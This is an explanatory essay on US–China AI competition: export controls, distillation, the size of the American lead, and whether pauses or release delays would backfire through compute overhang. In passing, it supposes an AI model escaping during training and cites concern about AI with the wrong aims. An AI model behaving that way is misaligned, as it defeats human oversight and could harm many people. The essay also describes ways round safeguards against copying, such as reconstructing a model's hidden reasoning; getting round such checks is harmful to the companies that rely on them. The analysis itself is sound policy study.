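Economists led by Matteo Crosignani at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. According to a summary by Albertson and colleagues, the suppliers lost market value, profits and jobs, partly because they stopped selling to Chinese firms in general, not only to the restricted ones. The Chinese customers found new suppliers in China and other countries. Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found that American suppliers earned lower profits, and that their patents were cited less and lost value.

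The Center for Strategic and International Studies, however, found no loss of innovation among American firms. This is compatible with the evidence on profits, because a company that loses Chinese customers can keep its research budget if others are eager to buy. Demand for AI chips has been so strong that Nvidia could tell investors to expect no revenue from China. A supplier of ordinary electronics may not have other buyers. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that American firms in the sanctioned fields did not patent less overall, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors did.

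The evidence that controls have slowed innovation is weak for the biggest AI chipmakers but stronger for firms that depended heavily on Chinese customers or partners. ASML, a Dutch company also subject to the controls, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so tighter limits on chipmaking machines could cost it far more than chip limits have cost Nvidia.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

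In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones on reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but many people took it as a sign that the controls had failed.

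According to one reading, scarcity forced DeepSeek to become efficient. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 limits by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote unusually detailed software to get around those slow connections, and used a model design in which only a small part of the network processes each word. A company with unlimited access to better chips would have had less reason to do this.

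Defenders of the controls replied that R1 appeared too early to test them. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and for many calculations it was as fast as the chip it replaced. DeepSeek could therefore have built its models largely with hardware bought before the rules tightened. Defenders expected the controls to have more effect later, as the old chips aged and frontier models needed more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

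Both readings can be partly right. As a rough measure, what a developer can achieve depends on its computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power. The controls speed a developer up only if

(efficiency with controls ÷ efficiency without) × (computing power with controls ÷ computing power without) > 1.

If the controls halve DeepSeek's computing power, they must also double its efficiency to leave the company no worse off. A 50% efficiency gain would be impressive, but it would still leave DeepSeek with three-quarters of the effective computing power it would have had. The gain must also be measured against the efficiency DeepSeek would have reached anyway. Developers everywhere keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, because even a company with plenty of chips can use what it saves to build a better model.

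Comparing Chinese developers would help to separate the readings, because some had bought many chips before the rules tightened and others had not. If scarcity drives efficiency, those with fewer chips should have improved their efficiency faster, after allowing for differences in talent and money. The timing of particular methods matters too. DeepSeek's way around the H800's slow connections plausibly resulted from the controls, but a method that the company was already developing before October 2022, or that American developers adopted at about the same time, probably didn't.

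The readings also imply different outcomes in later years. If the controls were merely slow to take effect, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind where they would otherwise have been as their old chips became inadequate. Rented and smuggled chips make this hard to test, because a company that keeps pace may have adapted to scarcity or may never have experienced much of it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each developer used, including abroad. Internal records of training runs that a company cancelled or shrank for lack of chips would be more direct evidence that the controls slowed it down.

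DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers could use them too, and on more chips. Even if the controls led DeepSeek to develop those methods, China might have gained little on the United States, because AI would have advanced faster in both countries. Neither side in the argument usually mentions this possibility.

### How could anyone measure the effect on China's best chips and models?

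None of these studies estimates when China's leading chips or AI models would have appeared without the export controls. This is hard to estimate because China is a single case. The synthetic control method would need other countries with comparable chip industries that the export controls did not affect, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all sell to China or compete with it.

A more promising approach would repeat the 2007 design within the chip industry. The United States has restricted exports of some kinds of chipmaking machines but not others. Researchers could record how quickly Chinese toolmakers reached a given level of performance in each kind, before and after October 2022. If they advanced faster in the restricted kinds, that would support the critics, unless Beijing had moved engineers and money there from the unrestricted kinds and so slowed progress on those.

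Company plans and expert forecasts from before October 2022 could serve as another baseline. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker had planned to start mass-producing a chip in 2024 but started in 2026. If foreign chipmakers usually miss such targets by a year, the controls might account for about one year of the delay. A single case would prove little, since firms miss targets for many reasons, but comparing a few dozen plans for controlled and uncontrolled products would be informative.

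The sale of H200s might have tested the effect of loosening the controls. If hundreds of thousands of American chips had reached China in 2026, researchers could have checked whether Huawei lost orders and cut its investment, as the argument about a protected home market implies. Beijing kept the chips out, which prevented most of that test.

The rule on remote access may provide a better test. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Chinese developers that relied on rented American chips stand to lose much more than those that owned their hardware. If the renters then buy more Huawei chips and their models improve faster than before relative to the owners' models, the critics will have evidence much closer to their claim than a count of patents from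 2013. If the renters' models fall behind, the controls will have slowed those developers, at least at first.

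## If American developers slowed down, would Chinese developers overtake them?

American officials often give competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down. On 22 September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead. Reuters reported both remarks, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

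Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his first essay on pacing, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. On that view, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay.

The argument that Chinese developers would overtake American ones assumes that they would keep the same pace if the Americans slowed down. mtslive points out in *America First* that if Chinese developers depend on American models for their progress, they wouldn't necessarily take the lead when those models improve more slowly. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

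Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and American developers halve their pace. If the Chinese developers keep their own pace, they catch up after 14 months. If they can only match each American model seven months after its release, they never catch up, however slowly the Americans advance. If the Americans stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up after about seven months in either case, because they could still learn from the models already on sale. Those who relied on copying would then find it harder to go further.

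### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Scores for individual models are uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, runs from 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the scores of two OpenAI models released eleven months apart, o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). An average over many models is therefore more reliable than a comparison between two, which can easily misjudge the lag by several months.

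The lead may also have shrunk for part of 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, so their lag was probably closer to four months than seven. The gap seemed to be growing again by the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months.

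These figures are based on model release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is the writer's own judgement.

How long the United States could slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead in months, but people who say that China has almost caught up often measure the gap in test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7%, and Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites Stanford's finding that China had nearly erased the American lead. If the best American model scores 90% on a test and the best Chinese one scores 87.6%, the difference is 2.7%, but the last few points may take months to gain. Scores can also make the gap look large. On an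 index by the firm Artificial Analysis that Tom's Hardware quotes, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, shortly after a change in method that put the Chinese models slightly further behind.

### Computing power and copying

ChinaTalk explains the lead with an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the seven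 that Epoch observes.

Distillation is only one way Chinese developers benefit from following American ones. They also copy methods and buy cheaper data, so ChinaTalk suspects that they gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from following. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this help.

The close match between the calculation and the observed gap is weak evidence for IFP's numbers. The calculation takes the months of lead that computing power provides and subtracts the months that copying wins back. Both inputs are uncertain, and the observed gap can only be used to check the difference between them. A lead of 10 months with 3 won back would fit equally well.

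In the Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how much computing power copying saves. Ho's evidence includes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs.

| Model | Competition-level mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
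| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller copies kept much more of R1's skill in mathematics than of its skill in science, so the value of copying depends heavily on which skills a developer wants. Ho thinks the evidence weakly suggests that, across a broad range of skills, copying reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several. He doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

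Ho's conclusion is consistent with IFP's figure. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Regaining 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to having four times as much computing power, a several-fold saving. But IFP also relied on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so the two estimates share some evidence. Saif Khan, who has written on pacing for IFP, says in the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. That restates the same estimate, so it is probably not separate confirmation.

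Ho considers two other ways for a developer with few chips to keep up. It could invent better methods faster than its rivals, but testing them also takes computing power, and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. It could also copy published methods, but American companies can copy Chinese ones just as easily. Neither route helps the follower much more than the leader, whereas training on the leader's outputs does, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

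### What would limits on computing power cost?

ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with working out how the United States might pace its developers. It then considers two broad kinds of policy. One restricts what companies use to build AI, such as computing power or AI that does AI research. The other lets companies keep building but delays the release of new models.

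For a limit on computing power, the lead that remains is roughly

lead = 3.25 months × (number of doublings in the American advantage) − months won back by copying.

If American developers gave up half of their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold. That is one doubling, or 3.25 months of lead before copying is counted. If Chinese developers always win back 6.5 months by copying, the actual lead would shrink by the full 3.25 months. But a smaller lead leaves them less to copy, so they might instead win back half of whatever lead the Americans would otherwise have. The actual lead would then shrink by half as much.

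| Computing power American developers keep | Advantage | Lead from computing power | Lead if copying wins back 6.5 months | Lead if copying wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 0 months | 3.25 months |

On these figures, American developers could give up half of their computing power and stay ahead, but they might lose their whole lead if they gave up three-quarters. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restrictions of this kind would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

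The figures describe the lead that would eventually remain if the limit lasted. A company that lost half of its chips tomorrow would keep the models it had already trained, and its lead would shrink over the following months. The number of months' lead that a given advantage provides could also change. A 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead only if the combined effect of more chips and better methods grows 16-fold in 13 months. If progress sped up and that growth took only six months, the same advantage would give a six-month lead.

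Many safety rules would take up far less computing power than this. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander says the main proposals would require companies to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. He argues that the cost is tiny next to that of a training run, and that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years of lead. Even if such rules used up 1% of a company's computing power, the loss would be about a seventieth of a doubling, or between one and a half and three days of lead at either IFP's conversion rate or Alexander's.

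This is a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure would hand the lead to China. It is less persuasive for rules that mainly cause delay. If a company had to stop training for a month while somebody ran a test, it would lose up to a month even if the test were cheap.

Amodei's waiting period is a rule of that kind, since it burdens developers by delaying them. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, or a little over four months. Even if Chinese developers did not slow down, an American lead of seven months would shrink to about three. If the lead were only four months when the rule took effect, the same delay would eliminate it.

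### What would later releases cost?

A release delay works differently because the company keeps developing new models while the finished one waits. Some release delays already happen in the United States. After Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, the White House created what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes as a de facto system of advance approval for frontier models.

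Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0 and normally releases it in month 2, and a Chinese developer matches it in month 9. If the Chinese developer spends those seven months copying the released model, each month the release is postponed delays the Chinese developer by a month, up to month 15, when it could have finished building the model alone. If it doesn't rely on copying, it finishes in month 9 whatever the American company does.

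| Extra delay | American release | Chinese match, if it relies on copying | Chinese match, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 2 | month 9 | month 9 |
| 6 months | month 8 | month 15 | month 9 |
| 9 months | month 11 | month 15 | month 9 |

The American company has the model in month 0, so its real lead is at least nine months in every case. With a six-month delay and a rival that copies, the gap between public releases stays at seven months while the real lead grows from nine months to 15 months. With a nine-month delay and an independent rival, the Chinese model comes out two months before the American one. Anyone looking only at public releases would think China had taken the lead, although the American company would still be nine months ahead.

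ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the real lead and perhaps to widen it. But a company earns nothing from a model it can't sell, and with less revenue it may buy fewer chips, which would eventually slow development. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Delaying a release also doesn't reduce dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model escaping during training.

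### What if copying matters little?

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, thinks people overrate distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he responds to Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that three Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, collected about 150,000, which he considers negligible for training a language model. MiniMax collected over 13 million and Moonshot 3.4 million. Lambert estimates that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. He thinks that is enough to improve a model meaningfully but isn't crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities, and that it would be hard to say how many months of progress it was worth.

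Lambert's main technical reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from the successes and failures of its own attempts at tasks, so a developer can't replace those attempts with somebody else's outputs. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model could learn to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples. Lambert also argues that a copy can surpass the original. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet.

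The scale of copying has grown since he wrote. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. More messages do not prove a larger benefit, but companies would be unlikely to make this effort, and risk American sanctions, for something they considered worthless. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House says Moonshot trained K3 with illicitly obtained American data and on banned American chips in Thailand. Outsiders can't settle this without Moonshot's training records.

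If Lambert is right, Chinese developers would slow down less when the Americans did, which supports the officials' argument. But the American lead would also depend less on computing power, which weakens the argument. If copying does nothing to shorten the lead, a 16-fold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only seven months, so each doubling adds 1.75 months instead of 3.25. Halving American computing power would then shorten the lead by 1.75 months, leaving more than five. This assumes that Chinese developers are not simply better at using their chips. A critic can't say both that copying is unimportant and that each unit of American computing power adds a great deal to the lead, unless something else explains how developers with a sixteenth of that power stay so close.

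Other analysts believe Chinese developers copy heavily and draw hawkish conclusions from it. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed by a few months because each one follows a round of distillation from American models, and that the American lead might otherwise be far larger than seven months. The institute wants to stop the copying. But if its explanation is correct, China could not easily overtake a slower America, because once it caught up it would have nothing more advanced to copy.

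### New safeguards and fewer chips

American companies have recently made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be distilling them, which means harvesting their outputs to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Both companies are measuring their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

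ChinaTalk describes some of these ways. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through servers abroad, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect, because a customer who uses Claude to write software can see each action it takes and check whether the result works.

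If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. Release delays would then do less to slow Chinese developers, who would already be working without American outputs. The benefits of the safeguards and of release delays therefore overlap, so adding them together would count some months twice.

Better safeguards could also make Chinese developers more independent in the long run. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House and believed that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. If Chinese developers had built their own training data and methods, an American slowdown would slow them less. The same article reports a claim that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would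 probably be working on self-driving cars, so Chinese companies have followed American ones in what they work on as well as how they do it.

Chip supply has become a larger obstacle for some Chinese developers. IFP estimates that rented foreign computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If Chinese developers lost all the rented computing power, the American advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 21-fold, which would add 1.3 months to the American lead at IFP's rate. If they lost the smuggled chips too, the advantage would reach about 29-fold and the lead would grow by 2.8 months in total, almost enough to offset a halving of American computing power.

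The effects would vary between companies. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release and may not appear until early 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, but smaller companies must keep releasing models to raise money, and a long delay could ruin them.

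Chinese chips can't soon fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has begun making a type of memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, American developers will have less room to slow down after 2027 than they have now.

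### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The estimates so far assume that progress continues at a familiar rate. They become less reliable if American companies use their best models to build better ones. These companies have better models than their rivals and can run more copies of them, which Ho thinks could widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. A pause would then set the leader back more than it would today.

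Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, meaning that Chinese developers would need seven months at their own pace to reach the current American level. Suppose also that the Americans would move twice as fast as the Chinese, which is roughly the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic. In three months without a pause, the Americans would make six months of progress at the Chinese pace and the Chinese would make three, so the lead would grow to ten months. If the Americans stopped completely for those three months, the lead would shrink to four. The three-month stop would therefore reduce the lead by six months compared with not pausing.

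| | Lead at the start | Lead after three months |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 7 months | 10 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months | 4 months |

This is the strongest reason to worry about a short pause. Even so, the Americans are still ahead in the second row. They have lost three months of their original lead, and the other three months of the difference between the rows are a gain they gave up. The example also assumes that Chinese developers learn nothing from the faster American models. If they depended on copying, they would speed up when the Americans did and slow down when the Americans stopped, so the difference between the rows would be smaller.

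The danger is greatest if a stop lasts longer than the lead. Suppose the Americans stop for eight months just before their models become good enough to double the speed of research. Chinese developers reach that point after seven months, double their speed and make two months of progress in the eighth. When the Americans start again, they are two months behind instead of one, and both sides are moving at the faster pace. The outcome depends heavily on whether Chinese developers would have enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. With a sixteenth of the computing power, they might gain much less from the same models.

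In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that companies are moving towards automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much that would speed up progress. They would extend the American lead over China first and then, if slowing down becomes necessary, give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. American companies would keep their chips and customers, so they should lose less of their lead than if they stopped completely, though they would still give up some of the speed that automated research might bring.

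### Why do some people expect China to pull ahead?

Predictions that China is about to catch up have a mixed record. In April 2025 Lennart Heim forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. On Epoch's index, they came within a few months of American models but did not match them. Heim's larger point was that the United States would keep an advantage in total computing power, and that this would matter more than how the best models compared at any one time.

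Other arguments rest on China's talent, electricity and data. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a developer without enough advanced chips can't turn spare electricity into much computing power. Chinese and American companies train largely on the same public internet, where Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the content. Qian concludes that none of these advantages would help China much during a slowdown. That is convincing for a pause of a few months, but over several years, more electricity and home-trained researchers could matter a good deal if Chinese chips improved.

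China could also make better use of its computing power by pooling it. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China has 15% of the world's AI computing power and puts two-thirds of it into a single national project. That gives the national project 10% of the world total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The American advantage would then be at most twofold, or 3.25 months at IFP's rate. The AI Futures Project still expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. Its scenario assumed weak enforcement of export controls and quick centralisation, so it is close to a worst case for the United States. But if an American slowdown prompted Beijing to pool its chips, the lead could shrink faster than estimates based on separate Chinese companies imply.

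Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the word "race" oversimplifies two different strategies. Private investment drives American companies towards larger models, while Chinese policymakers put more weight on self-reliance in chips, lower costs and AI in physical machines. If the two countries want different things, having the best model does not mean that a country has won. A lead could still matter for particular dangers, because a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems gives its owner an advantage until others have one as good. A joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in such abilities.

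The claim that every month counts also depends on what happens when the lead runs out. If some capability would give its first owner a lasting advantage, even a one-month lead could be decisive, and losing it disastrous. But if the second country to reach each level gets much the same benefits half a year later, letting a lead shrink from seven months to four means losing some sales and influence, which may be worth it for a safer model. Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down could not say how large it would have to be. Unless they specify a size, no lead will ever count as large enough, and their argument rules out ever slowing down.

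### Would Beijing slow down too?

There is no direct evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to American restraint, because the United States has never deliberately slowed its frontier developers by law. Reactions to the debate in September 2026 were suspicious. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that talk of slowing down was a way to put pressure on China and that no company would really do it. Amodei's essay gave such critics some grounds for suspicion, since it called for tighter chip controls along with slower development. But the opinions a state newspaper chooses to print are poor evidence of what Beijing would do in an actual slowdown.

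When the United States allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, the Chinese government in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to use domestic alternatives. This suggests that Chinese policy depends more on China's own aims than on what the United States permits, although China was responding to a loosening of American rules rather than a restriction on American developers.

China may also become cautious for its own reasons. Writers at ChinaTalk expect a Chinese company to build a model as capable as Mythos before long, and consider whether Beijing would license such models, lock them down or let companies release them freely. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* adds the possibility of full nationalisation. If Beijing restricted its developers because a Chinese model frightened it, the restrictions would come some months after similar American ones, because Chinese models reach each level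 later. They would look like a response to the American restrictions even if Beijing had ignored those.

The events of autumn 2026 could easily mislead people in the same way. Soon after OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work, Zhipu missed the date for its flagship and Tencent warned of delays. But the safeguards against copying and the rule on rented chips arrived during the same few months, and both are simpler explanations for the Chinese delays. A better test would need a delay in American releases while the supply of chips and the defences against copying stayed the same. Researchers could then check whether Chinese developers who copied heavily slowed down more than those, like ByteDance, that say they have stopped copying.

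## Would a pause be followed by a burst of faster progress?

A pause might backfire even if no rival gained from it. Critics expect better chips and methods to build up while developers stop training larger models. They expect this overhang to produce a burst of progress when the pause ends.

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, set out the argument in 2023, when campaigners wanted companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It has five premises:

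1. Developers stop training more capable models.
2. Chips keep improving as they would have without the pause.
3. The pause ends suddenly.
4. Developers can use the better chips at once.
5. The jump that follows is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

Belrose expected chips to keep improving during a pause because most proposals left them out. Graphics chips have many other uses, including video games, so politicians would find them harder to restrict than AI training. She considers a sudden jump in capability dangerous because developers make AI safe by trial and error. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they can see how it fails, correct it and use it to help check the next one. A sudden jump leaves little time for this, and she thinks such jumps account for almost all of the risk that AI with the wrong aims causes a catastrophe.

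Much of Belrose's case concerns the pause governments would actually adopt. An ideal pause would bind every country capable of building powerful AI, and governments would lift it gradually. She expects a realistic one to cover only some countries, leave chips unrestricted, and end hastily as developers elsewhere catch up and pressure on politicians grows.

If developers elsewhere kept advancing during a pause, the world's best models would keep improving. The paused companies might jump forward when the pause ended, but part of that jump would only bring them level with models that already existed abroad. A pause that didn't cover every developer should therefore produce a smaller worldwide jump than a complete pause of the same length, whatever its other harms.

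Belrose also doubts that lifting a pause gradually would solve the problem, because the computing power that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without the pause. Whether it would depends on how quickly the regulator raises the limit. The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). After a one-year pause, returning to the old trend within two years would mean fitting three years of growth into two, or about 11-fold growth a year. But a regulator could let the limit rise only five-fold a year from its level during the pause. Training runs would then grow at their old rate and remain a year behind the old trend.

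### How much computing power would build up?

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of *t* years, a dollar would therefore buy

2^(*t* ÷ 2.5)

times as much as before. Ten years gives a 16-fold gain and twenty years a 256-fold one. Six months gives about 15%, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for his waiting period gives 5% to 7%.

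Chips have since improved faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Total computing power has grown faster still, because companies also spend more on chips each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

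| What grows during the pause | Growth per year | 60 days | 90 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, at Belrose's rate | 1.3-fold | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 7% | 10% | 22% |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 17% | 27% | 61% |
| Largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 22% | 34% | 81% |
| Computing power in a frontier training run | 5-fold | 30% | 49% | 124% |

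The right row to use depends on what limits developers when the pause ends. Performance per dollar is the right input only if their budgets stay the same. In a pause of a few months, chips they had already ordered would keep arriving, so total capacity is a better measure of what builds up. It is still approximate because Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

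The last row shows roughly how much computing power developers would have used without the pause. Training runs grow faster than total capacity partly because companies devote a growing share of their chips to these runs. A developer that fully caught up after 90 days would train a model with about 49% more computing power than its last one, the same amount it would have used by then without the pause.

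None of the faster rates can continue for a decade. Growing 2.6-fold each year for ten years would multiply computing capacity by about 14,000. Better chips would provide about a 54-fold increase, so spending would have to rise about 260-fold, from nearly $1 trillion a year to more than the world economy produces.

Chips also improve less evenly than the averages suggest. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. During a 90-day pause, it would have risen by about 1% in the earlier period and 19% in the later one. Chip supply can also increase suddenly. The total computing power of the chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

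More computing power does not translate directly into ability. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if developers stopped completely for 90 days and then recovered all the lost ground at once, the best score would jump by about 3.5 points. That is slightly less than the four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same calculation, a five-year stop would be followed by a jump of 70 points. Belrose's argument is therefore much more worrying for a pause of several years than for one of a few months.

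### Has this happened to other technologies?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents among the 135 entries in a database of technology costs and output, and in 21 case studies by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then a burst that returned to the trend. When he found one, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the burst. He summarized his results as showing no examples of overhang in other technologies.

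The land speed record was the closest match to a pause followed by faster progress. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. It did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and another lull followed. Heninger notes that few people put much money into the record, and that somebody might have used a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more. But higher stakes would not smooth out AI progress under a legal ban, because the ban would stop even the developers with the most to gain.

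Optical cables are a closer match for a pause followed by a burst of progress, but their pause came from the technology itself. Engineers needed three improvements at once to build the fourth generation of cables, so it came late and brought a large gain. Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but he could not find usable figures on production costs. Americans drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make, though many things besides cost affect how much people drink.

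Many of Heninger's graphs show no clear trend, so a burst that returned to the trend would be hard to recognise. More importantly, most of the technologies never had a pause with an outside cause, so they can't show what follows one. Of the cases he examined for a burst, only the land speed record and Prohibition clearly had an outside pause that later ended. One was followed by something like a burst, and the other lacks the necessary data. The search shows that bursts of this kind are rare in the history of technology, but it provides little evidence of how often they follow an outside pause.

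A reader offered the US Navy as a counterexample. Between the wars, a treaty limited battleship building while aircraft improved greatly. After the treaty ended in 1936, the United States built warships on an enormous scale, and by the reader's count its aircraft carrier strength grew about eight-fold during the Second World War. Heninger found a similar pattern in naval tonnage for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He concluded that the data were too unreliable to use.

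War is also a confounder. The approach of war helped end the treaty, and it also gave the United States a reason to build warships, as any war with Japan would have. Similarly, a scare about a rival could lead a government to lift an AI pause. The government would probably also spend more on AI because of the scare, and some of the progress that followed would come from the new money instead of the stored chips.

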